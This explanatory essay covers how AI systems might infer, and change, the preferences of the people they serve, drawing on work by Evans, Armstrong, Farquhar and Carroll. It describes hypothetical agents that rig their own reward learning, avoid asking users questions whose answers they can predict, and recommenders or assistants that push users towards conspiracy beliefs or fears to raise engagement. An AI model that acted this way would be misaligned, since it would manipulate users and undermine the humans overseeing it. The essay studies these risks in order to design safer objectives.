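Suppose a woman has always enjoyed thrillers at 8 and comedies at 6, but she has seen few thrillers and expects to enjoy them at 5. Under the Boltzmann formula, she picks a thriller 27 per cent of the time. Once she has seen enough thrillers to learn how much she enjoys them, she picks one 88 per cent of the time. A system that ignored her beliefs would conclude that she had gone from preferring comedies by 1 point to preferring thrillers by 2, while a system that accounted for them could conclude that she had preferred thrillers by 2 points from the start.

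The second system would also serve her better. It would suggest thrillers straight away, whereas the first would recommend comedies until her tastes seemed to change. The second system also wouldn't gain anything by misleading her about films, because a false belief changes what she picks but not how much she enjoys it.

The same reasoning offers a way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, although their numbers are identical. The earlier and later Bob may both want accurate information and disagree only about whether the theories are true. If the theories are false, his fixed preference is against showing them. The earlier and later Diana may both want to be fit, but when tired she gives too much weight to the effort of the next half hour. If so, her fixed preference is for the nudge. Nobody has to decide whether the earlier or later self is authoritative, because the preferences of both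 are evidence about the same reward function.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, turn part of this view into an algorithm. They describe a person by several unknowns:

- how much each option is worth to them;
- what they believe about the world;
- how steeply they discount the future, with a reward after a delay of d multiplied by 1/(1 + kd);
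- whether they foresee that this discounting will change their mind;
- how random their choices are.

The algorithm works out how likely each combination would make the observed choices, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination.

In their test, a person walks across a grid to find somewhere to eat. In one episode, the person takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch is closer to the start, so someone who knew about both and simply wanted doughnuts would probably have gone there. A naive planner would behave this way, like the man who means to keep his wine and then drinks it early. The person must value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop.

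Evans and colleagues then used three episodes in which the person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a long detour that avoided the doughnut shop. Counting choices suggests a preference for doughnuts, but the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54 per cent agreed with the algorithm, give or take 7 points, which is weak support because they were split almost evenly. Better support came from 120 people who had seen the person choose the café on earlier occasions. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both the stop at the doughnut shop and the detour.

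### Watching someone who is still learning

The people in this model can be wrong about the world, for example about whether a noodle shop is open, but they know their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who have to learn theirs. A learner repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards from a fixed reward function, R*, which it has to discover from experience. A predictor sees the choices but not the rewards, and tries to work out R*. In the paper's example, the predictor is a recommender and the learner is a user who tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers most.

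How much the predictor can find out depends on how the learner learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has "no regret", which means that the reward it loses per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then simply assume that the learner's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. With several states, it loses at most one extra point per state.

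However, the predictor may learn nothing about the other options. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers. She may find everything else worthless, or she may enjoy every genre equally and watch thrillers out of habit. In both cases she makes the same choices and has no regret, so if the service runs out of thrillers, the recommender has no basis for choosing what to offer her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the predicted rewards will shrink to zero.

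A less consistent learner reveals more. In their other model, the learner follows the Boltzmann formula using its current estimates of the rewards, and the estimates approach the true values. It keeps choosing worse options now and then, and how often it does so shows how much worse they are. For two options, the predictor can estimate the difference in reward as

(1/β) × ln(share of choices that were A / share that were B),

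where β measures how reliably the learner picks what it thinks is better.

Suppose β is 1 and A is truly 1 point better. For its first ten choices, the learner knows nothing and picks each option half the time. After that, it knows the true rewards and picks A 73 per cent of the time. Calculated from the expected shares of choices, the estimated difference is about 0.89 after 100 choices and 0.99 after 1,000. The early mistakes stay in the record, but their share of it shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with an error bound that is looser when the learner rarely chooses some options.

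The predictor needs the correct value of β. If β is set to 1 when the true value is 2, every difference in reward comes out twice as large as it should. This is less serious here than it was for real-time reward, because doubling the only reward function in use doesn't change which policy is best.

They assume that R* is fixed, so their results don't show that people's preferences are fixed. They also acknowledge that real people, unlike their Boltzmann learner, don't end up with perfect estimates of what everything is worth to them.

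### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

A man who comes to like olives after ten attempts may have discovered that he likes them, or he may have acquired the taste by eating them. The player in *Overcooked* clearly acquires a new preference. People's tendency to rate a thing higher after choosing it is also hard to describe as discovering a preference they already had.

A defender of fixed preferences can keep the reward function fixed by describing what people want more generally. On this view, the man always wanted enjoyment, and olives give more of it to someone who is used to them. But a system that maximises enjoyment has the same incentives as one that maximises real-time reward. The robot in *Overcooked* would still block the plates so that the player comes to enjoy onions. So treating preferences as fixed protects people from this kind of influence only if what they want is more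 specific than enjoyment.

### When a system can steer what it learns

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' predictor only watches, but an assistant also acts, and its actions affect the evidence it learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while they are maximising it. A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that takes the complete history h of actions and observations and gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h). The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

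Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h),

where the first sum covers the possible histories and the second the candidate reward functions. It can therefore raise its score by doing well, or by ending up with a reward function that is easy to do well by.

Armstrong's post *Reward function learning* (2018) uses a household robot to illustrate the problem. The robot's job is either cooking or washing, and it considers the two equally likely unless it moves a lever that sets the job. Cooking two pizzas earns 1 point if the job is cooking and nothing if it is washing. The robot loses 0.05 points for each turn before it switches off.

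| | Score if the job is cooking | Score if the job is washing | What the robot ends up believing | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then switch off | 0.95 | −0.05 | either job, 50 per cent each | 0.45 |
| Cook, then set the lever to cooking | 0.80 | −0.20 | cooking, for certain | 0.80 |

The second plan is 0.15 points worse whichever job is the right one, but the robot still chooses it. Walking to the lever gets no work done and only makes the cooking the robot has already finished count in full.

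Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same for every policy. The robot's process fails, because going to the lever changes the average from half cooking and half washing to all cooking.
- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where μ runs over the environments the agent might be in.

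Suppose we replace the lever with an owner who has already decided what the robot should do. Asking the owner is then an uninfluenceable way to learn the reward function, because the robot finds out which job is right but can't affect the answer.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is meant to win a chess game, playing White or Black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that its reward comes from losing. The chance that it ends up wanting White to win is 50 per cent either way, which makes the process unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) describes such cases as unstable, because they generally become riggable if the agent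 can get extra information. If the chess agent knew how the coin would land, it could choose which side to want to win.

Unlike the robot, an agent with an unriggable process at least never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove this. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if one reassigns the reward functions it might learn.

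Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents in a small grid where a child has to find out which career to aim for. Collecting money scores 10 if the right career is banking, collecting a stethoscope scores 1 if it is medicine, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent accepts the first answer it gets from either parent. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one that aims for the career she would name if asked.

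| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its score | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal chances | asks the father, who is closer, and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

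The middle row is the most worrying for a personal assistant. The agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, it can count half of the 10 points for the money. An assistant that learned this way might avoid asking its user whether they want something when it can predict that they would say no.

The comparison agent uses a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an example. In an hour, someone will write down a reward function and put it in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever is in the envelope can write the reward function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise what people would have written had they never switched it on, because what it writes is no evidence of what they would have written. This construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable, provided the system can work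 out what would have happened.

This protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can also be a bad one. *Reward function learning* points out that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, as is a reward function that never changes. A stipulated θ* therefore cannot be steered, even if it is completely wrong.

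With real people, there may be no settled answer to find. In the discussion below his post, Armstrong says that asking people about their preferences teaches both them and the AI something, and also creates preferences they didn't have before. He thinks one can't cleanly separate these effects, and that people need new preferences to be created because their existing ones are so incomplete. A commenter replies that the system needn't predict how its questions will change people. It could ask whatever seems most informative, act on its best guess and stay open to correction. Armstrong answers that a series of informative questions could still lead someone to a terrible conclusion. The commenter's design seems to remove the reason to plan such a series, much as TI-ignoring agents have no reason to protect their reward function, but the questions could still change people as a side effect.

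### Separating bias from preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system couldn't work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if it couldn't steer what it learns and had perfect evidence of how the person would act in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality and bias and turns R into behaviour. Observing the person reveals only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

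Consider again the man who eats the doughnuts he had sworn off:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| to eat doughnuts | he picks what he wants most |
| to avoid doughnuts | he gives in to temptation |
| nothing in particular | he eats doughnuts whatever he wants |
| to avoid doughnuts | he always picks what he wants least |

All four explanations fit the man's behaviour. In fact, any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Asking the man doesn't solve the problem, since his answer is also behaviour that such a planner could produce.

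Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose a sensible explanation says that someone pursues R fairly well. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of R but is so bad at getting it that they behave in exactly the same way. The reversed explanation takes hardly any extra code, and a system that acted on it would do the reverse of what the person wants.

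Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. "He wants to do exactly what he does" needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify his biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support the claim that absurd explanations can be simpler, but leave it as a conjecture. Even without it, the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the sensible one.

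Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues' algorithm contains several. It allows for temptation and false beliefs, but not for a person who always aims for the worst option. Its probability of 0.59 also rises if one assumes in advance that people rarely choose at random. These assumptions are sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people must share many like them, because people often agree about what someone else wants. So inference isn't hopeless, but a designer who infers θ* has already made some of the judgements that inference was supposed to replace.

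The result also affects the claim that preferences never change. A planner can depend on everything that has happened to a person, so an unchanging reward function fits any sequence of choices, however erratic. Bob's behaviour therefore can't refute the claim that he wanted the same thing throughout, or support it over the claim that he changed. Even if he did want the same thing throughout, we couldn't tell what it was from his behaviour alone.

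### If the choice of θ* is right

Even with the right θ*, a system can have a reason to turn the person into someone who no longer holds it, as when the assistant made Derek a poet. Suppose a surgeon performs four operations a week, and her well-informed self scores each at 10. An assistant could raise the weekly score from 40 to 50 by coaching her into emotional detachment, so that she performs five. But the detached surgeon might care more about her record than about her patients.

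Carroll and colleagues count influence away from θ* as a weakness of privileged reward, but it is a problem mainly when θ* leaves something out. If her well-informed self would also put the loss of her compassion at 15 points a week, detachment scores only 35, and the assistant leaves her as she is. This works only if the state records her compassion. If she had considered the loss and put it at only 5, detachment would score 45, and it is hard to see why the assistant should protect her from a change that her best judgement approves.

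The same influence can make such an omission hard to notice. If the designer forgot about compassion, a surgeon who would have complained at first becomes detached after a few months of coaching, and may then be quite content. A designer who isn't certain of θ* therefore has a reason to keep people able to object, even where θ* doesn't reward it.

Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with privileged reward if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour. In a narrow task with an obvious impairment, such as giving medicine to the delirious patient, a designer can choose that function with some confidence. A long horizon is then an advantage, because the system can plan a whole course of treatment without gaining anything from changing who judges it. For a news feed, the designer would need one reward function that was right about every user's politics, friendships and use of time,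 and cannot yet obtain one by stipulation, idealisation or inference.

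## Judging by what the person would have wanted without the system

A designer who can't pick the right preferences for every user of a news feed could judge the feed by the preferences each user would have had without it. Those preferences would still change as people grew older, changed jobs and made new friends, and the feed would adapt to them. But the feed would gain less by making users easier to please, because its actions wouldn't affect the preferences used to judge it.

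Natural shifts reward turns this into an objective. At each step, it weights every reward function by the probability that the person would have held it under the inaction policy, written π_noop:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Suppose a man who uses a recipe app has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a vegetarian within a year if the app does nothing. As a meat-eater he scores a steak recipe at 8 and a lentil recipe at 3, but as a vegetarian he would score them at −20 and 9. Weighted by these probabilities, the steak recipe's score a year from now is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−20) = −0.4, and the lentil recipe's is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8. The app should therefore suggest lentils by then, although he will probably still prefer steak.

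Averaging scores this way requires a common scale for the two selves. The formula also keeps using the average after the year is over, when the app could find out whether he eats meat. A designer could let the app start again from his current preferences, but those may include changes the app caused.

If Bob starts out natural, he stays natural when the system does nothing, so the system never shows him conspiracy content. If he starts out influenced, he would recover after one step without the system's involvement. The objective therefore uses influenced Bob's scores for the first step and natural Bob's for the rest. Over ten steps, the best plan is to show the content once and then stop, for a total of 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. This delays his recovery by one step, whereas optimizing initial reward would have prevented it.

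However, Bob never recovers if the system makes a new plan at every step. He is still influenced at the second step, so the new plan again begins with influenced Bob's scores and another showing. Carroll and colleagues report this result.

### Changing people as a side effect

Natural shifts reward can also lead a system to change people who would otherwise have stayed the same. Without encouragement, Derek keeps his ambition to be a poet, so the objective scores every step by that ambition and the assistant makes him an unhappy poet, as it does under initial reward. Similarly, a reader who gets only ordinary articles stays trusting, so the objective scores clickbait as a trusting reader would, and the system recommends nothing else.

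In these cases the change in preferences is a side effect, but with the man who wants to drink two units of water a day, the assistant benefits from the change itself. His target without the assistant would be two units, so the assistant can still raise its score by frightening him into aiming higher, as it could under initial reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that would remove this incentive. They divide the state into two parts. The delicate part, Z, holds things that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as political beliefs. The robust part, S, holds everything else. The system then chooses an action as follows:

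1. It takes some default behaviour, such as doing nothing.
2. It predicts how Z would develop under that default.
3. For each action it could take, it predicts S and the reward as if Z still followed the default course.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted return.

In a causal diagram, this removes the arrows into Z from S and from the system's present and future actions. The arrows out of Z remain, so people's preferences still affect what they do and what counts as a good result. Because no path leads from the action to Z, the system has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

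Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural shifts reward, but the two treat the water drinker differently. Natural shifts reward replaces only the reward function used to evaluate his drinking. A path-specific objective also predicts his drinking as if his target were still two, so frightening him has no predicted effect.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. An agent that predicts its reward as if the person stayed on the path gains nothing from pushing, so it takes the long path. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it plans again from the new situation and takes the short path.

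They say we often want this flexibility. But it also stopped influenced Bob from recovering, because a system that replans from his present state takes the effects of its own earlier influence as given.

The predictions are also hard to check. Over more than one step, experiments generally can't measure the effect of an action along only some of its causal paths. For example, a designer can't observe how someone reacts to a new feed while their beliefs develop as though they had never seen it. The method therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions.

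### Whether removing the incentive is enough

Even with perfect predictions, a path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate state is "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm by accident. They compare a state that is easy to manipulate but stable to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart with the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences in many directions. They accept that stability is hard to prove and that a single counterexample can disprove it.

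Their own experiment is such an example. They used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because they thought it fine for a recommender to win loyalty through good service.

To decide which recommenders population-based training should copy, Farquhar and colleagues replaced users' actual interests with a default version. They tried three defaults:

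- the interests users had at the start;
- the interests they would have developed with a random recommender;
- the interests predicted by a simple rule, under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three defaults reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training, without much loss of accuracy. The random-recommender default did slightly better than the other two.

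Users' interests still changed, and they changed somewhat even when a recommender chose the articles at random. The new objective had removed the reward for changing users, but an accurate recommender changed their interests faster than a random one because it kept showing them the same topics. Krueger and colleagues had built this effect into the simulation, so the experiment isn't evidence of how stable real users' interests are. It does show that a designer needs to measure the changes as well as remove the incentive.

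### Forbidding any departure from the natural course

Constrained real-time reward rules out side effects directly. It maximises

E_π[ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

but only over policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

The main objection to real-time reward was that a system could raise its score by changing the person. If the system can't do that, letting people judge each moment as they live it looks much better. Derek doesn't become an unhappy poet, and the water drinker keeps his original target. If Bob's system could also show him a weather forecast that he scored at 12 and that didn't change his views, it would show him the forecast at every step.

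The constraint has to cover the person's state after the last step. Carroll and colleagues' formal definition covers only the states up to the start of that step. Taken literally, this would let a recommender end a series of ten articles with clickbait, because the reader would become disillusioned only after the last state the constraint covers.

Matching probabilities also leaves a more serious gap. Suppose that, without the system, a man would be equally likely to become a football fan or a cricket fan, and that each sport is equally likely to have more matches to show. The system can wait to see which sport has more matches and then make him a fan of that one. He still has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a football fan, so the policy meets the constraint, even though the system has shaped his tastes to fit what is easier to show. The chess agent that could reverse its goal exploited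 a similar gap. To close the gap, the designer would have to compare what happens to the same man in the same circumstances with and without the system.

In practice, the constraint is more likely to forbid too much. A chatbot that corrects a date in someone's essay may slightly raise the chance that they become interested in history, and the constraint would then forbid the correction. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy. Almost anything a real assistant says could change someone a little, so an assistant held to strict equality could do very little.

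### Allowing small departures

An obvious remedy is to allow small departures, for example by requiring that the person's preferences follow their natural course with a probability of at least 95 per cent. We can calculate for ourselves what this would mean for Bob over ten steps. Leaving him alone earns 100, and showing him the content at every step earns 800. The best policy under the relaxed constraint leaves him alone 95 per cent of the time and otherwise influences him throughout:

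0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 800 = 135.

One user in twenty becomes a complete conspiracy theorist, which amounts to 50,000 people in a service with a million users like Bob. The designer may have hoped that everyone would change slightly instead.

If users differ, the system does best by using its allowance on those who bring the most reward after they change. Suppose some users would score each showing at 200 instead of 100 after becoming conspiracy theorists. Influencing one of them earns −100 + 9 × 200 = 1,700, a gain of 1,600 over leaving them alone, compared with a gain of 700 for a user like Bob. The system would therefore start with the people likely to become most absorbed in the content.

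The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty whenever the system changes someone. Influencing Bob gains 90H − 200 over a horizon of H steps, so a penalty of 1,000 protects him only at horizons of up to 13 steps. For a given horizon, the penalty protects either all people like Bob or none of them, depending on whether it exceeds that gain.

A limit on how much the system may change any one person's preferences would spread the changes more evenly, and some people might want such a limit. But someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, and small changes can add up if the limit resets after each update. With only two possible states, as in Bob's case, the limit either permits a complete switch or forbids any change.

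### A penalty tested on simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a penalty on a simulated feed. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one. The user's preferences are a vector u, each item is a vector x, and the user's engagement with an item is uᵀx, which is larger when the item matches the preferences more closely.

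A developer can see what people pick but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues estimated the preferences as follows:

1. They trained a neural network on records of which items users had seen and picked.
2. From each user's history, the network estimated how likely the user was to have each possible set of preferences at the next step.
3. A version of the Boltzmann formula turned these estimates into predicted picks, and training brought the predictions closer to the actual picks.
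4. To try out a new recommender, they drew a simulated pick from its first selection, added both to the history, and repeated the process.

The records covered 10,000 simulated interactions of ten steps each. The method predicted preferences nearly as well as calculations that used the true rules for how the simulated users changed. It still did fairly well when the formula for users' choices was somewhat wrong.

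They then trained recommenders on a sum of three equally weighted scores. The first, real-time reward, was engagement by the user's current preferences. The second, initial reward, scored the same picks by the user's initial preferences. The third approximated natural shifts reward by scoring the picks by the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender.

The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people towards them. These are the average total scores for four recommenders trained on the true simulated users:

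| Preferences used to score the picks | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards a narrow range of preferences. Users' choices then had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences, or by those they would have developed with a random recommender. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced long-horizon engagement by about 30 per cent, to less than an ordinary myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

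The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this total, so its higher total is expected. The users' preferences are better evidence. They stayed closer both to where they started and to how they would have developed with a random recommender.

A developer with real users would have to rely on the learned model for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but badly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one. The unpenalised recommender's true score, measured by the preferences users would have developed with a random recommender, was −1.83, while the model's estimate was 1.48. The estimate for the penalised recommender was much closer, at 4.41 against a true score of 4.43.

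They chose a simulation in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out, so learning how those preferences change may take far more data.

### What a feed does when it does nothing

Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender as a substitute for having no recommender. Ideally, they would have used the preferences people would develop if they could see and take in everything available, but nobody can collect data from such people.

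A random feed still depends on which items are available. Suppose it shows Bob conspiracy content with probability q at each step, so that from the second step on he is influenced with probability q. Under natural shifts reward, showing the content then scores 200q − 100 on average and leaving it out scores 10 − 110q. Showing it scores higher when q is above about 0.35, so if more than about 35 per cent of a site's items promote conspiracy theories, the objective favours showing them to Bob at every step after the first. Anyone who can upload enough of these items can change what counts as his natural course.

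Other defaults have similar problems. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary articles as inaction, because that is what they expect a site that ranks items by users' votes to show. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A feed that shows the newest posts first would favour whoever posts most often. If the default is no feed, the designer has to guess how people would otherwise spend their time.

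Without the app, many users would open another one. Suppose Bob uses two apps, and either one alone would make him a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. If one app does nothing, the other still influences him, so he becomes a conspiracy theorist in each app's baseline. By the formal definition, neither app influences him, although he would have stayed natural without both. Under natural shifts reward, each app would even show him conspiracy content from the second step on, because influenced Bob is the one who judges it. To avoid this, the baseline has to switch off both apps together, and someone has to decide which other systems it should switch off.

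### When the system has already changed someone

The inaction policy describes what happens if the system does nothing from now on. For someone who has used the system for years, this may be very different from never having used it. Suppose Bob's change is permanent, and the company adopts one of these objectives only after turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system did nothing from today, he would remain one, so under these objectives that counts as his natural course. A system optimizing either natural shifts reward or constrained real-time reward would then show him conspiracy content at every step. A company could therefore change its users first and adopt the objective afterwards.

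Using the person as they would have been without the system as the baseline would prevent this, but after ten years nobody could say much about that person. That person might also be the wrong one to serve. A woman who has learned Spanish through an app and now enjoys Spanish novels would get recommendations for someone who can't read them.

### Why the natural course may not be good

A reasonable moral argument for using inaction as the baseline is that developers are responsible for what their system changes in a way that they aren't for what would have happened anyway. If nobody knows which preferences are better, and nobody has asked for help, it seems sensible to leave people to develop in their own way.

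The argument is weaker when someone wants help. A smoker might give a high score to a life without cigarettes or cravings, even though he would go on smoking if left alone. Natural shifts reward would help him quit, because he would have wanted to quit without the system's influence. Constrained real-time reward wouldn't, because losing his cravings would change how he evaluates cigarettes. The same constraint would prevent a maths tutor from making a pupil like algebra more, even if the pupil had hoped for that.

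Carroll and colleagues object to both objectives because optimizing either one means giving up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had on their own. ParetoUD instead uses inaction as a minimum standard, requiring a policy to be no worse than inaction under every reachable reward function.

The problem is clearest for the delirious patient. Without his medicine he stays delirious, so delirium is his natural course. Natural shifts reward scores each dose by his delirious preferences, at −100, so a system maximizing it withholds the medicine. Constrained real-time reward forbids the dose because it would make him lucid. Once lucid, he would want every dose, but neither objective counts his lucid preferences, because he would never have them without the medicine.

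## Requiring agreement or compromise among the selves

For the delirious patient, a designer could instead consult both the delirious self and the lucid self. The system might do only what neither self objects to, or the designer might give each self a weight and look for the policy with the highest weighted sum of their rewards.

### A policy that no self rates below inaction

Carroll and colleagues build an objective on agreement, which they call ParetoUD. For each reachable cognitive state θ, let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of policy π when R_θ scores every step. ParetoUD accepts a policy if it meets two conditions:

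- Unambiguous desirability: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ, so no self rates the policy below inaction.
- Pareto efficiency: no other policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

Inaction always meets the unambiguous desirability condition, because it is never worse than itself. Without the efficiency condition, a system could therefore do nothing even when every self wanted its help.

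In a finite problem, some policy always meets both conditions. We can find one by giving every self any positive weight and choosing, among the unambiguously desirable policies, one with the highest weighted total. If another policy were better for one self and no worse for the rest, it would also be unambiguously desirable and have a higher weighted total, which contradicts our choice. So the chosen policy is Pareto efficient.

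### Taylor's choice of career

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. If Taylor becomes a cook, that self will rank cooking first, and if Taylor becomes a teacher, that self will rank teaching first. All three possible selves rank staying stuck last. These numbers fit the rankings:

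| | Stays stuck | Becomes a cook | Becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Score by Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Score by Taylor the teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The cook and the teacher disagree about what is best, so the case is normatively ambiguous. ParetoUD still rules out leaving Taylor stuck, but it permits either career or a coin toss between them.

The objective doesn't need a common scale, because it only compares a self's scores with other scores from the same self. Multiplying all of the cook's scores by a thousand, or subtracting 20 from each, wouldn't change which policies qualify. The objective also protects the person whom real-time reward influenced in a way both selves opposed.

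Without a common scale, however, ParetoUD can't choose between the careers. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that later research could look for a fair way to share the gains among the selves. Until then, a company with a contract from a catering college could have its system steer everyone like Taylor into becoming a cook and still satisfy the objective.

### One objection is enough

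In Bob's case, only inaction meets the requirement. Natural Bob scores each showing of conspiracy content 110 points below doing nothing, so he rates any policy that might show it below inaction. The delirious patient's case has the same numbers. His lucid self now has a say, but his delirious self can still refuse the medicine for both of them.

Under ParetoUD, even a self that never comes to exist can have a veto. Suppose the system could also persuade Taylor that all work is degrading, and that Taylor would then score staying stuck at 5 and either career at 0. ParetoUD would then forbid recommending cooking or teaching, even if the system would never argue against work.

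Each new kind of self that a system can produce adds another possible veto on its policy. If every new self had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, the policy would have a 36 per cent chance of being accepted by all of twenty selves and less than a 1 per cent chance with a hundred. One person's possible selves probably agree more than that, so the real decline would be slower. This strictness is partly reasonable, since a system that can turn people into almost anyone should be used cautiously. But it also means that ParetoUD could allow one system to give Taylor some advice and forbid another to give the same advice, because of an argument the second system could make but never does.

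Even a self that would lose only a hundredth of a point can block a gain of a thousand points for every other self. The designer can't dismiss its objection as trivial, because comparing one self's loss with another's gain requires a common scale.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is very conservative, but reply that if no action is acceptable to every self, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That is a good answer for a feed whose main effect on Bob would be to make him a conspiracy theorist, but a poor one for the patient, who would then stay delirious only because that is what happens by default.

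A narrower test would reduce the number of vetoes. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew seeks a replacement for the "as judged by themselves" test, after Paul and Sunstein had shown that a nudge can change the self who judges it. Carroll and colleagues describe his proposal as requiring people to agree, both before and after the nudge, that it was beneficial. They present unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test to whole policies and every reachable self.

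Under the narrower test, the system can recommend a career, because the Taylor who despises work counts only if the system creates that Taylor. The test still rules out the conspiracy content, because natural Bob objects to it beforehand, and unhappy Derek would object to his life as a poet afterwards. But the patient goes without his medicine, because he refuses it before the first dose.

### Influence that every self accepts

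ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks wrong. Frightening the water drinker into a higher target gets him to drink the two units he originally wanted, so his original self prefers it. His frightened self also prefers two units to one, because two is closer to his new target. Carroll and colleagues therefore list frightening him as an optimal policy under ParetoUD, although they find it hard to say whether it is acceptable.

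The man's new anxiety doesn't count against the policy because it lowers every score his frightened self gives, including the score for inaction, and so cancels out of the comparison. To count it as a loss, the designer would have to compare the frightened man's scores with the calm man's. ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale because it never makes that comparison, but this also means it can't detect when a change has made someone more miserable in general.

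Another gap comes from using totals. Suppose the system can also show Bob football, which natural Bob scores at 120 and influenced Bob at −100, the same as doing nothing. One football match makes natural Bob 110 points better off than inaction, which exactly offsets one showing of conspiracy content. Over ten steps, the system could show five of each:

| Over ten steps | Do nothing | Five football, five conspiracy | Ten football |
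|---|---|---|---|
| Total by natural Bob's scores | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
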